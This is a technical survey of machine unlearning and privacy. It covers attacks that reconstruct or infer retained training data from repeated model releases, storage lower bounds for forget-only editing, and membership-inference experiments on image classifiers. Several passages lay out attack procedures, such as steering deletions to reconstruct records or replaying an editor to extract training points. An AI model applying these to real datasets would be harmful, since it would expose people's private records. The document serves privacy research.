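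With k = 10 and four queries, the attacker starts with 120 stars. Any estimate from 110 to 130, divided by 30, rounds to 4, so the curator has to answer query 4. After 30 deletions, 90 stars remain, and the curator has to answer query 3. At 105 stars, halfway between, either answer is acceptable. This tolerance allows a single release to be private, because the curator never needs the exact number of stars. It weakens the attack by only a constant factor, and the attack takes 3kn controlled records instead of 3n².

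In the final version of the task, the curator must answer t queries at a time. In the example, with t = 2, the attacker needs only 60 stars. The curator answers queries 3 and 4 with 60 stars present, and queries 1 and 2 once 30 remain. In general, the attacker needs n/t releases and 3kn/t stars.

If t is too large, the curator can't perform the task privately even once, because answering more queries about the same people takes more noise. The one-time algorithm in the proof adds normally distributed noise with variance 16t log(1/δ)/ε² to each answer. The error stays well below √n as long as t is a vanishing share of n. If t is n/k for some slowly growing k, one release contains too few answers for reconstruction, but k releases contain all n. This is how the number of controlled records falls to ω(1).

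The theorem is consistent with the composition bounds for differentially private releases. The attack needs more than about 1/ε² releases, and by then those bounds are too weak to rule out reconstruction.

### The unusual δ

The first part of the theorem requires only that δ approach zero, at any speed, which is a weaker condition than usual. An algorithm that publishes each person's record with 1% probability satisfies (0, 0.01)-DP, yet with a million people it exposes about 10,000 of them. Researchers therefore normally want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Jain and colleagues, for example, require it to be far below ε/T for a series of T records.

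Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice is not standard, but note that it still prevents an attacker from reconstructing, say, 1% of the records from a single release. They also state that the theorem holds for any ε and δ if the attacker controls slightly more than log(1/δ)/ε² records. With a fixed ε and the much stricter δ = 1/n², that is slightly more than log n, so the result does not depend on the weak δ. The parameters in their appendix give ε³ instead of ε², because the attacker uses up about 1/ε stars per release, but this makes no difference when ε is constant.

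"Slightly more than a constant" can still be a large number. Suppose the one-time algorithm satisfies DP with ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, and the attacker wants a guarantee of recovering at least 90% of the records. Combining the noise in the proof with the bound of 16E² + 1 mistakes gives about 35,000 releases. For a 99% chance that they all select the right queries, the attacker needs about 95 stars per release, or 3.3 million in total. These figures are a new calculation from loose bounds, so a smaller attack may well succeed. They hardly depend on n, so the attacker would control a third of a percent of the records in a dataset of a billion people, but a dataset of a million people would be too small for this version of the attack.

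### Which definitions of unlearning allow the attack

If perfect retraining satisfies a definition of unlearning, that definition cannot rule out the attack, because in this task a curator who retrains after each deletion request reveals nearly everything. Some algorithms that satisfy the definition may not leak, but satisfying it does not guarantee protection for the people whose data remains.

Most definitions of unlearning use retraining as the standard. Cao and Yang (2015) set this standard, and Cohen et al. list later versions by Ginart et al. (2019), Guo et al. (2019), Neel et al. (2021), Sekhari et al. (2021), and Gupta et al. (2021). These versions differ in how they measure closeness to retraining and in whether requests may depend on earlier outputs. Exact unlearning, as Cianfarani and Cohen define it, also uses this standard.

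Retraining also satisfies two definitions that do not use it as their standard. Deletion-as-control, from Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), compares the real world with one in which Alice never supplied her data but everyone else behaved as if she had. After she deletes her data, the curator's internal state must have a similar distribution in both worlds. Godin and Lamontagne (2021) require that the curator's state could be simulated from what everyone except Alice and the curator has seen. A curator who retrains keeps only the remaining records, which meets both requirements.

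Some stricter definitions exclude retraining, so the attack does not apply to them. The simplest approach is to publish one differentially private output, with enough protection to cover everyone who might withdraw, and then ignore all deletion requests. Deletion-as-compliance, from Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), requires that neither the curator's state nor anything other people see depends noticeably on whether someone who deleted their data ever took part. In a weaker definition from Gao and colleagues (2022), a person contributes two records and deletes one, and other people must be unable to tell which was deleted.

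Cohen and colleagues object that these definitions forbid too much. Both deletion-as-compliance and its relaxed form rule out an exact sum. They even rule out a bulletin board where people post messages and later remove them, because other users see a message before its author deletes it.

Chourasia and Shah (2023) consider someone who chooses deletions after seeing earlier outputs. Their definition requires that, after a record is deleted, one could simulate the next output from the other records alone. This also rules out the bulletin board. An observer could have Alice's message deleted, and then Bob's if her message mentioned him or Charlie's if it did not. A simulator without Alice's message cannot determine whose message should disappear next.

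### Releases that are harmless alone

Another weakness of Chourasia and Shah's definition is that it examines each output separately. It can therefore miss leaks like the one in Cohen and colleagues' bit-string example, where the curator publishes a random string z and then, after a deletion, publishes z ⊕ y for some remaining record y. If y is 01, the four possible values of z (00, 01, 10 and 11) give 01, 00, 11 and 10, so the second release is as random as the first. Each release alone satisfies differential privacy with ε = δ = 0.

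Together, the two releases reveal y, because the scheme amounts to encrypting a record with a perfectly secure key that has already been published. In a simpler version, the curator uses the deleted record instead of y, which exposes the target. Testing each release separately cannot detect either leak.

The scheme works only if the curator stores z or passes the previous release to the deletion procedure, so independent retraining avoids the leak. In the star task, fresh randomness does not prevent a leak, because the accurate answers themselves reveal the information.

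### What carries over to ordinary training

The theorem disproves the general claim that people who stay in a dataset are safe as long as every edit matches retraining. One artificial task is enough to disprove this claim, but it does not show that ordinary training behaves the same way.

In the star task, deleting a few dozen meaningless records makes the curator answer an entirely new set of questions about everyone else. Retraining an ordinary model without a few dozen examples usually means answering almost the same question again, and the old model already revealed much of what the new one does. Fu and colleagues did find that unlearning in ordinary models leaks additional membership information about retained data, but membership inference is a much weaker result than reconstruction.

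The number of releases is a further obstacle, since few developers would publish 35,000 versions of a model. Processing deletion requests in small groups would give little protection, because the attacker needs a new release only about every 95 deletions. Publishing rarely would help more. If the observer saw only the versions before and after all the deletions, and the curator had computed each with independent noise, the two together would still be (2ε, 2δ)-DP. The theorem therefore has little bearing on someone who compares two versions of one model.

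Some ordinary algorithms leak under faithful deletion, though far more slowly. In k-means clustering, the attacker needs the group sizes to recover a point that changes groups, and Cohen and colleagues show how to work out those sizes from the centres. In the example with the points 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 and 12, deleting the 12 moved the left-hand centre from 3 to 2 and the right-hand centre from 9.33 to 7.33. Let m be the original size of the left-hand group and p the number of points that left it. Writing the new sum of the right-hand group in two ways gives p = (28 − 3m)/16. Of the sizes from 1 to 6, only m = 4 makes p a whole number, so the attacker learns that one point moved out of a group of four.

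Cohen and colleagues simulated this attack on points from a uniform distribution and from a mixture of two normal distributions. It recovers individual points but not the whole dataset. Exact cluster centres are also not differentially private to begin with, so the objection to the exact median also applies to k-means.

Other tasks allow a curator to be both faithful and private. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for sums and other linear statistics, histograms and some forms of clustering. If two histories lead to the same surviving data, and the data remain identical from then on, the curator's later outputs must have the same joint distribution. For a running count, the curator attaches random noise to blocks of time and reuses it, instead of drawing independent noise for every release. Each released count is the true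 count of surviving records plus the noise for the relevant blocks. The noise does not depend on the data, so it holds no trace of deleted records, and the whole series of releases is differentially private. The error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of releases.

Reflecting every update accurately can still compromise privacy, even for a natural statistic. *Counting Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model with Differential Privacy* (Jain, Kalemaj and colleagues, 2023) studies counts such as the number of students who belong to at least one club. If students can join and leave freely, any private curator must sometimes make errors of at least order T^(1/4) over T updates. In the proof, the attacker again asks a question, deletes the records used to ask it and starts over. The difficulty comes from students who keep joining and leaving. If no student's status changes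 more than w times, the error need only be about √w, apart from logarithmic factors. When students join once and can then only leave, as in a dataset that accepts only deletion requests, w is at most 2 and the error stays small.

However, the algorithm that achieves this is not faithful. It adds more noise after a history with many additions and deletions, so its output can depend on data that has since been deleted. Kaplan and colleagues prove that a curator that is both private and faithful, and must handle any sequence of additions and deletions, needs errors of order T^(1/4) even when nothing is deleted. A faithful curator's output can depend only on the surviving data. Any set of surviving data could also have arisen without deletions, so the curator has to add as much noise after a history with few changes as after one with the most.

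## What a model must store to be edited without its training data

An editor that uses the retained data for every request can gradually reveal them. A forget-only editor, which sees only the trained model and the examples to delete, can reveal no more about the retained data than the model already contains. But Radić and colleagues show that many standard learners store too little for such an editor to match retraining. A model that does store enough must contain far more information about its training data than ordinary training leaves in it.

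### Identical models that need different edits

Suppose two hospitals each train a classifier on test results from 1 to 100, setting the threshold at the lowest result with a positive label. That result is 40 in both hospitals, so both publish 40 as their model. The next positive result is 41 in the first hospital and 90 in the second. If the patient with the 40 withdraws from each, retraining moves the threshold to 41 in the first and 90 in the second. A forget-only editor receives the same input in both cases, the model and the withdrawn record, so any fixed answer is wrong for at least one hospital. Choosing at random does not solve this, because the probabilities of answering 41 and 90 add up to at most 1, so the editor is right at most half the time for at least one hospital.

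Radić and colleagues call this a shared-deletion example: N datasets of the same size that all contain a set U of at most m examples. Training on any of the datasets gives the same distribution of models, or distributions within a small divergence δ of each other. After U is deleted, retraining on what remains of dataset i gives a model in a region Eᵢ with probability at least 1 − κ, and any two of these regions are at least Δ apart. For the hospitals, N = 2, m = 1, Δ = 49, and both δ and κ are 0.

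The gap Δ can be large for other learners too. Suppose a threshold learner takes the midpoint between the highest negative and the lowest positive example. If all examples are whole numbers from −10 to 10, the gap can reach 9.5. For the median, suppose five people supply −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 in one dataset and 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 in another. Both medians are 0. If two people who supplied a 0 withdraw from each dataset, the medians become −10 and 10, the two ends of the allowed range. A single withdrawal can produce a gap of at most 10.

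A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes with the shortest vector w for which y⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 1 on every example x with label y = ±1. Let two datasets both contain the point (0.1, 0) with label +1. The first also contains (0.1, 0.1) with label +1 and (−0.1, −0.1) with label −1, while the second contains (0.1, −0.1) with label +1 and (−0.1, 0.1) with label −1. Training gives w = (10, 0) on both. Training without the shared point gives (5, 5) on the first and (5, −5) on the second, so the correct decision boundaries are at right angles. The distance between these two vectors is 10, and it grows without limit as the points move closer to the origin. If the learner returns only the direction of w, the distance is always √2, but the boundaries are still at right angles.

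The problem is not limited to these learners, which depend on a few critical examples. It also affects any learner that minimizes the number of training errors, provided its class of functions has a finite teaching dimension. The teaching dimension τ is the number of labelled examples that is always enough to identify any function in the class. For thresholds on whole numbers, τ = 2, since a negative example at 4 and a positive one at 5 leave only the threshold 5. Suppose U contains three copies of each of these examples. One dataset consists of U plus a negative at 2 and a positive at 3, and another consists of U plus a negative at 7 and a positive at 8. Training on either dataset gives the threshold 5, which makes one mistake, while every other threshold makes at least three. After U is deleted, the thresholds should be 3 and 8 respectively. However, this request removes six of the eight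 examples, so the general result does not show that small requests are a problem for every such learner.

### How large the error must be

Radić and colleagues measure fidelity with the Rényi divergence. For two distributions P and Q and an order α > 1, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log ∫ (dP/dQ)^α dQ,

where log is the natural logarithm. They require it to be at most ε in both directions between the editor's output after deleting U and its output when it receives the retrained model and an empty request. The empty request lets the editor add noise even if the learner itself is deterministic. An editor that always returned zero would meet this condition with ε = 0, so there is also a condition on usefulness: given a model w and nothing to delete, the editor must return something within a distance r of w, except with probability Γ(r).

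Now take a shared-deletion example in which training gives exactly the same distribution on all N datasets. Choose r below Δ/2 and write u = κ + Γ(r) and γ = (α − 1)/α. If u is between 0 and 1, then

ε ≥ log N + (1/γ) log(1 − u) and ε ≥ (1/γ) log((N − 1)/N) − log u.

The proof widens each region Eᵢ by r. The widened regions still do not overlap, and for each dataset the reference output falls in that dataset's region with probability at least 1 − u. The editor has the same output distribution for all N datasets. Its probabilities for the N regions add up to at most 1, so for some dataset its output falls in the correct region with probability at most 1/N. For that dataset, the divergence must be large enough to account for the difference between 1/N and 1 − u.

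With two datasets and α = 2, ε must be at least 3.2 when u = 0.01 and at least 12.4 when u = 0.000001. The minimum rises because the more precisely the editor returns a model that needs no change, the easier its wrong answers are to detect. For the support vector machine, an editor that adds normally distributed noise of a fixed size cannot guarantee any finite ε, because the correct answers can be arbitrarily far apart.

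No such bound can hold for every learner, because if a learner stored its entire training set in the model, the editor could delete the right records and retrain.

### How much the model has to hold

Suppose, then, that forget-only editing does work. Draw the dataset S at random from a known distribution, and let M be everything the editor receives apart from the examples to delete. Consider K alternative requests U₁, …, U_K, each applied to the original M, and let Wᵢ be the model that retraining would give after request i. If Wᵢ has q possible values once the earlier requests and results are known, and the edited model differs from Wᵢ with probability at most β, then

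I(M; S) ≥ Σᵢ [H(Wᵢ | W₁, …, Wᵢ₋₁, U₁, …, Uᵢ) − h(β) − β log₂(q − 1)].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy term counts only the information that the i-th retrained model would add to the earlier ones, so information that several requests would reveal is counted once. The other terms lower the bound to allow for errors, with h(β) = −β log₂ β − (1 − β) log₂(1 − β). In these terms, β is capped at 1 − 1/q, the error rate of blind guessing. This form of the bound applies to deterministic learners, for which β is at most e^(γε)η^γ, where η is the probability that an empty request changes the model.

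The proof starts from the fact that M and the retrained models are connected only through S. M therefore contains at least as much information about S as about the requests and the retrained models together. The chain rule for mutual information splits the latter amount into one term per request. The editor computes its output from M and Uᵢ, so M contains at least as much information about Wᵢ as the edited model does. Fano's inequality then limits the uncertainty about Wᵢ that remains once the edited model is known. Determining whether the edited model is wrong takes at most h(β) bits. In the fraction β of cases where it is wrong, determining which other value is right takes at most log₂(q − 1) more bits.

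The threshold learner shows how large the requirement can be. Divide N positions into n equal bins and place one example at a random position in each. Examples in the first m − 1 bins are negative and the rest are positive. With N/n = 1,024, the ordinary learner returns the position of the lowest positive example, which holds 10 bits of information about the data. Request i deletes the i lowest positives, along with enough negatives to make m deletions. Retraining would then return the next positive, whose position in its own bin is worth another 10 bits. With m = 100 and at least 200 examples, the bound gives:

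| Recovery error β | Least information the model must hold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 bits |
| 0.01 | 982 bits |
| 0.1 | 853 bits |
| 0.5 | 400 bits |
| 0.9 | 53 bits |

The more faithful the editor, the more the model must contain about the people in its training data. The figure for exact editing is nearly the best possible, because a learner that stored its 101 lowest positive examples would hold 1,010 bits, and after any single request for up to 100 deletions, the lowest example left on its list would be the correct threshold.

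Such a model is dangerous to publish. Suppose someone has the model and an exact editor that handles every request of up to 100 examples. On their own computer, they use the editor to delete the positive example at the current threshold, and it returns the position of the next one. They then go back to the original model, delete both, and get the position of the one after that. After 100 runs, they have 100 further training records, without knowing any of them beforehand or contacting the company. This attack is a new derivation from the definitions. The original model already contains all 100 records, so the editor adds no information.

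The company could publish only the threshold and keep the rest of the list on its own servers. Outsiders would then have 10 bits until somebody withdrew. But each time the person at the threshold withdrew, the new threshold would reveal the position of another retained record, as it would after retraining.

### When the ordinary model reveals nothing

The contrast is more extreme in ridge regression, where a fitted model may hold no information about its training data but still need a lot of that information to be edited. In an example by Radić and colleagues, each person belongs to one category and has a label of +1 or −1. The fitted coefficient for a category is the sum of its labels divided by n + λ, where n is the number of people in the category and λ is a penalty. Every category has as many +1s as −1s, so every coefficient is 0 no matter how many people each category contains.

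If someone with label +1 withdraws from a category that had C people with each label, the sum of the labels becomes −1 and the correct coefficient is −1/(2C − 1 + λ). With λ = 1, this is −1/2, −1/4 or −1/6 for C = 1, 2 or 3. The editor therefore needs the number of other people in the category. The construction has one such unknown count for every eight examples, and each count contains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. For 800 examples, exact editing requires at least 158 bits and editing with β = 0.1 requires at least 102, while the ordinary output contains 0 bits.

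But this measure of error counts any difference between two models as a failure, however small. With λ = 100, the three correct coefficients are about −0.0099, −0.0097 and −0.0095. A developer who could accept an error of 0.0002 could store the middle value and ignore the counts.

The same paper gives similar results for a simple form of principal component analysis and for filling in a matrix from partial information about its rows. The formula for principal component analysis is the same as for thresholds. In a 100-by-100 version of the matrix problem, the fitted matrix is always the same, but exact editing requires storing about 525 bits.

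All these datasets are designed so that each request requires new information. In ordinary data, many requests might lead to nearly the same retrained model, which would reduce the amount of information that must be stored. The general theorem also doesn't imply that the stored information is easy to extract. The attack on the threshold model works because each answer supplies the record needed for the next request. In other cases, an observer may not know which records to ask about or may not have the editor. The theorem also doesn't specify what form the information must take.

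Radić and colleagues have not calculated the bound for any large neural network. These networks already memorize some of their training data, but nobody knows whether an editor could use that memorized data to make edits with a guarantee. Existing forget-only methods for language models are designed for weaker goals than matching retraining, such as stopping the model from producing certain text, and the theorem does not apply to those goals.

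### Storage depends on the learner and the task

The threshold figures depend on the rule that the threshold must sit at the lowest positive example. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) describes a different threshold learner that supports exact editing with very little storage when some threshold fits all the data. It uses binary search to find a threshold, stopping at the first one that makes no mistakes, and stores the number of mistakes at each threshold it tried.

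In an example with positions 1 to 6, there are negatives at 1 and 4 and positives at 5 and 6, and a threshold labels every position above it as positive. The search tries 3, which makes one mistake, then 5, which also makes one, and then 4, which makes none. If the person at 4 withdraws, the editor subtracts that person's mistake from the count for 3, which falls to zero, and returns 3. Retraining would also have stopped at 3. In general, deletions can make more thresholds fit but never fewer, so a search on the remaining data follows the same path and may stop earlier.

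The smallest dataset in the 1,000-bit calculation has 200 examples and 204,800 positions. For a dataset of that size, this learner needs to store about 160 bits, which is enough to handle any number of deletions rather than only 100. Both learners fit the training data perfectly, so a developer can greatly reduce what a model must store by choosing a learner whose answer depends less on the exact positions of individual records.

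Some tasks leave no such choice. *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies a curator who only has to answer whether any function in a given class fits all the remaining data. Take thresholds, which label every position negative up to some point and positive after it. Suppose there is a negative example at each of the positions 1 to 4 and a hidden set of positives, say at 2 and 4. To test position 1, delete the negatives at 2, 3 and 4. A threshold fits the remaining data, so there is no positive at 1. To test position 2, delete only the negatives at 3 and 4. No threshold fits, because position 2 has both labels, so there is a positive at 2. To test position 3, delete that positive and the negative at 4, and so on. The stored information must be enough to answer all these requests, so it must encode the entire hidden set, one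 bit per position.

The relevant property of the class is its eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of labelled examples in which two functions in the class can agree with all the examples so far and still disagree about the next one. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the stored information must grow at least in proportion to the eluder dimension or the number of examples, whichever is smaller. The usual measures of how hard a class is to learn, such as the VC dimension, do not predict this requirement. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, but thresholds still require storage proportional to the size of the dataset. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also construct a class that is easy to learn by such measures but needs that much storage even if each request removes only a fixed number of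 examples.

Less storage is enough for some hypothesis classes if few people will withdraw their data. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, a curator who expects at most one deletion needs to store only the examples whose removal would let a linear classifier fit all the others, of which there are at most d + 2. With more deletions, the storage needed grows roughly as a power of d, and the exponent rises with the number of deletions.

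These bounds are for a class of functions and apply to any algorithm for the task, whereas those of Radić and colleagues are for a particular learner, so they can distinguish between two threshold learners and can cover regression. The proofs have much in common, though. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues encode a secret in the choice of dataset, find deletion requests whose answers reveal it, and conclude that the stored information must be at least as large as the secret. Anyone who obtained the curator's storage could run the same requests and read the secret.

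Ghazi and colleagues also consider giving the information to the participants. Each person receives a ticket and returns it with any deletion request. The company arranges people as the leaves of a binary tree, and each ticket contains a short summary of every group that branches off on the path from the root to that person. When some people withdraw, the summaries on their tickets together cover everyone who stays. For a threshold learner that uses the highest negative example, a group's summary is the position of its highest negative. Ghazi and colleagues describe the tickets as encrypted. The smallest group on a ticket is one other person, so without encryption the ticket would reveal that person's position if their label is negative.

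### Storing less from the start

The bounds assume that the edited model must match retraining on all the remaining data. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) argue in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* that this standard is stricter than privacy requires, because an attacker cannot steal records that the company never kept. Their definition assigns each dataset S a subset S′, chosen without regard to who will withdraw. After the company deletes a set of records U, everything in the system must have nearly the same distribution as if the company had trained only on S′ without U.

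For a support vector machine, S′ can be the support vectors, the few examples that determine the boundary. If one of them is deleted, the editor retrains on the others. The result can differ from retraining on all the remaining data, because an example that wasn't stored might then become a support vector and move the boundary.

Each of the two hospitals, for example, could keep only its patient with the result of 40 as S′. When that patient withdraws, the system has no positive examples left and classifies everybody as negative. The edit meets the definition exactly and no longer depends on whether the next result was 41 or 90, but the classifier is useless.

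Lu and colleagues therefore keep a larger subset for linear classification. Their algorithm goes through the T training examples and keeps one only if those already kept do not cover its direction well. It keeps at most on the order of dT^κ log T examples, where d is the number of dimensions and κ is a setting between 0 and 1. With κ = 1/2, storage grows roughly with the square root of the dataset's size. The selection ignores the labels, and removing examples never makes a remaining one redundant, so the company does not have to repeat the selection after a deletion. Deleting an example outside the subset changes nothing. The accuracy guarantee holds for only a limited number of deletions inside the subset, and a smaller κ saves storage but lowers that limit.

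Lu and colleagues prove that the subset S′ without U reveals no more about the deleted examples than S without U does, which protects the people whose examples were deleted. People whose examples stay in the training data benefit unevenly, because someone who breaks into the system finds the complete records of those inside the subset and no records of the rest.

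## What experiments find about retained data after unlearning

The strongest results so far concern tasks and datasets that theorists designed to leak. On ordinary image classifiers, researchers have tested the more modest claim that an observer can tell retained examples from examples the model never saw. This often becomes easier after unlearning, but most of the experiments change several things at once, which makes it hard to establish that the fidelity of the edit is the cause.

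### When the observer sees only the edited model

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied what happens to the remaining examples when the most exposed ones are removed from a dataset. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each contain 50,000 small photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Their likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) tests whether a model was trained on a particular photograph. The attacker trains many models on random halves of the data, so about half of them have seen the photograph. For each model, the attacker records the margin between its scores for the top answer and the runner-up. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the margins of the models that trained on the photograph and another to the margins of the rest. To test a new model, the attacker checks which curve fits its margin better.

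Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 models to measure how often this attack was right about each photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset. At a false-alarm rate of one non-member in 10,000, the attack identified 1.5% of the members, almost all of them among the 5,000 photographs that were easiest to attack. It identified only 0.1% of the members among the other 45,000. The researchers then removed those 5,000 photographs and trained new models on the remaining 45,000, and the attack identified 0.6% of the members. Each model trained on about half of the 45,000, so correct identifications among them rose from about 22 to about 135 per model, with two or three false alarms.

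The name of the effect comes from the layers of an onion, since taking off the outer layer exposes the next. Carlini and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Noise in the measurements.** Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photographs.
- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random photographs, or the 5,000 that were hardest to attack, left the success of the attack almost unchanged.
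- **Duplicates.** The effect remained after the researchers had removed 5,275 duplicate photographs.
- **Limited room to memorize.** Removing memorized photographs might free capacity for memorizing others. The researchers therefore replaced the 5,000 with CIFAR-100 photographs that had random labels, which a model can only memorize. These newcomers did not protect the remaining photographs as the old ones had.

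A local explanation fitted better, in which an unusual photograph stands out less when the data contain similar ones and more once those are gone. The researchers took ten photographs whose exposure had risen sharply. The attacker's average advantage on these had gone from 0.42 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing just 25 influential photographs for each target, instead of all 5,000, produced more than half of that rise. For ten photographs chosen at random, removing the 25 most influential raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42. Support vector machines behave similarly, because when the examples that determine the boundary are removed, others take their place.

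This is good evidence that a faithful edit can expose retained data. The edit is perfect retraining, and averaging over so many models rules out a lucky training run. An editor that ignored the deletion request would have left the 45,000 at 0.1%. But the researchers did not try an approximate editor on the same request, so the experiment compares retraining only with doing nothing. The effect also depends on which data are deleted, and it disappeared when a random tenth was removed. However, people whose data are most exposed may well be the most likely to ask for deletion, and Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose deletions to expose a particular person.

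Unfaithful edits can expose retained data too. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each copy, it unlearned 40 different sets of 200 photographs, all of one class, which gave 10,240 edited models for each unlearning method. It then used a version of LiRA adapted to unlearning to estimate the probability that a photograph was in the training data, and compared the estimates before and after the edit.

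That probability rose for more than half of the retained photographs under two of the strongest methods, SCRUB and what is usually called Sparsity. SCRUB trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retained data and diverge from them on the deleted data. Sparsity continues training on the retained data while pushing weights towards zero. Under NegGrad+, which raises the error on the deleted data while lowering it on the retained data, the probability rose for nearly 70% of retained photographs. If an edit only shifted every score at random, about half would rise, so the NegGrad+ result is stronger evidence of a systematic rise than a bare majority would be.

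Hayes and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. Many approximate methods train the model further on the retained data, and a model that fits its training examples too closely responds differently to them than to new ones. This explanation does not involve fidelity. The comparison is with the original model rather than a retrained one, so it cannot show whether a more faithful edit would have exposed the retained photographs more or less.

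In *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied photographs that their owners had altered imperceptibly before release so that models would learn little from them. The researchers trained models on the altered photographs, unlearned those photographs and then tried membership inference on the clean originals. Fine-tuning and influence-based editing, which estimates how the deleted data changed the weights, often made the attack more successful. None of the three approximate methods consistently reduced its success to the level after retraining. The less faithful edits therefore often exposed more about the target, since the clean originals are versions of what the edit was meant to remove.

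### When the observer can compare two models

Researchers disagree about whether observers can usually access a model both before and after an edit. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, assume that an attacker sees only the final model, which they consider more realistic because the company releases the model after unlearning is complete. That assumption fits a company that edits a model before release, but not a service that people were already using when the deletion request arrived, which is the case Xue and colleagues consider.

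Their Dual-View Inference Attack relies on a difference in how predictions move. A network that has memorized a retained photograph tends to be confident about it both before and after the edit. Its confidence about a photograph it has never seen is more likely to shift. For each photograph, the observer therefore computes

Δ = (edited model's confidence in the correct label) − (original model's confidence in it).

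The observer first trains four substitute models on similar data and makes 16 unlearned versions of each. This gives them values of Δ for photographs whose membership they know. Because Δ must lie between −1 and 1 while a bell curve has no limits, they stretch the values with φ(Δ) = log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)). They then fit one bell curve to the members' values and another to the non-members', and classify a photograph as a member if its value is more likely under the members' curve.

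Suppose both curves centre on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for members and 0.5 for non-members. The observer would label a photograph a member if φ(Δ) lay within about 0.11 of zero, which corresponds to a change in confidence of about five percentage points. They would correctly label about 97% of members and 83% of non-members. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of these two rates, would be 90%.

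In the main experiment, a user has 5% of the training data deleted and the company retrains from scratch. Xue and colleagues then tested whether an observer could tell 500 retained photographs from 500 unseen ones. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and two networks, ResNet18 and the simpler All-CNN. The table gives the observer's balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing, using either one model's confidence or the change in confidence between the original and retrained models.

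| Data and network | Original model only | Retrained model only | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 0.822 | 0.833 | 0.914 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.821 |
| SVHN, All-CNN | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.822 |

The retrained model alone is only 0.002 to 0.016 more revealing than the original, so nearly all of the gain comes from having both models. An accuracy of 0.939 is high for membership inference, but the test contained as many members as non-members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, and the attack had the same error rate for members and non-members, only about 13% of the people it picked out would be members.

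Xue and colleagues' theorem about when the second model helps fails in both directions. As the example of halved confidence scores showed, an edit can change predictions by different amounts for members and non-members without adding information. An edit can also add information when the amounts are the same. Suppose the original confidence is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 in both groups, and the edit raises it by 0.1 for members and lowers it by 0.1 for non-members. The size of the change is 0.1 for everyone, but an observer with both models can identify every member from its direction. An observer with only the edited model would see 0.5 half of the time and could not tell members from non-members in those cases.

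The proof goes wrong by showing that the gain is at least as large as a certain quantity, and then assuming that a positive gain makes this quantity positive. A correct condition follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Let M be membership, and let s₀ and s₁ be the outputs of the original and the edited model. The gain over having only the original model is

I(M; s₀, s₁) − I(M; s₀) = I(M; s₁ | s₀).

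The second model therefore helps exactly when, among examples that the original model treated alike, its outputs still depend on membership. This flaw does not affect the attack, because the attack uses both the direction and the size of the change.

### Exact and approximate unlearning compared

Xue and colleagues found that attacks on retained data succeeded more often after exact unlearning by retraining than after three approximate methods, as would be expected if more faithful edits expose more. They attribute the difference to approximate methods disturbing the model's behaviour on retained data. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, for example, the retrained model classified all the retained photographs correctly, while the models produced by approximate methods classified between 98.4% and 98.9% correctly.

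In TC-UMIA, an attack by Fu and colleagues, the observer sorts examples into three groups: retained, deleted and never seen. The observer needs only the probability that the model gives to the correct label before and after the edit. A retained photograph might get 0.98 before and 0.97 after, a deleted one 0.98 and 0.40, and an unseen one 0.35 and 0.42. The difference between the two numbers separates deleted examples from the others but hardly separates retained from unseen ones, so the observer also needs the numbers themselves or their sum. The observer trains a small neural network to do the sorting, using a substitute model whose data they know.

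Fu and colleagues tested five unlearning methods. Full retraining and SISA are exact. SISA trains separate models on separate parts of the data, combines their predictions and retrains only the models whose data included a deleted example. The approximate methods are Sparsity, SCRUB and gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the deleted data. The table shows the results for retained data with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in percent. The F1 score combines the share of retained examples that the observer finds with the share of the observer's "retained" labels that are correct.

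| Method | F1 score | Found with 5% false alarms | Labelled members by an attack on one model, before and after | Labelled retained by TC-UMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (exact) | 80.8 | 44.3 | 82.0, 92.7 | 95.7 |
| SISA (exact) | 81.5 | 23.3 | 63.3, 74.4 | 79.7 |
| Sparsity | 78.6 | 24.3 | 82.5, 91.1 | 94.3 |
| SCRUB | 68.5 | 31.1 | 81.3, 86.9 | 87.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.4 | 14.9 | 82.4, 88.4 | 90.3 |

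Fu and colleagues find the same pattern in F1 scores for three networks, each tested on three datasets. Retraining scores higher than the approximate methods in 26 of 27 comparisons. The exception is ResNet-18 on CINIC-10, where Sparsity scores 67.8 and retraining scores 63.8. Together with Xue and colleagues' result, this is the most direct evidence that faithful edits expose more retained data.

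However, the result depends on the measure. In the last column, SISA has the lowest figure of the five methods, as it does on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the two other datasets for which Fu and colleagues report this measure. SISA is as exact as full retraining, so the way of training matters more here than the fidelity of the edit. SISA's predictions come from several models, each trained on part of the data, and the retained examples were already less exposed before the edit, at 63.3% against about 82% for the other methods.

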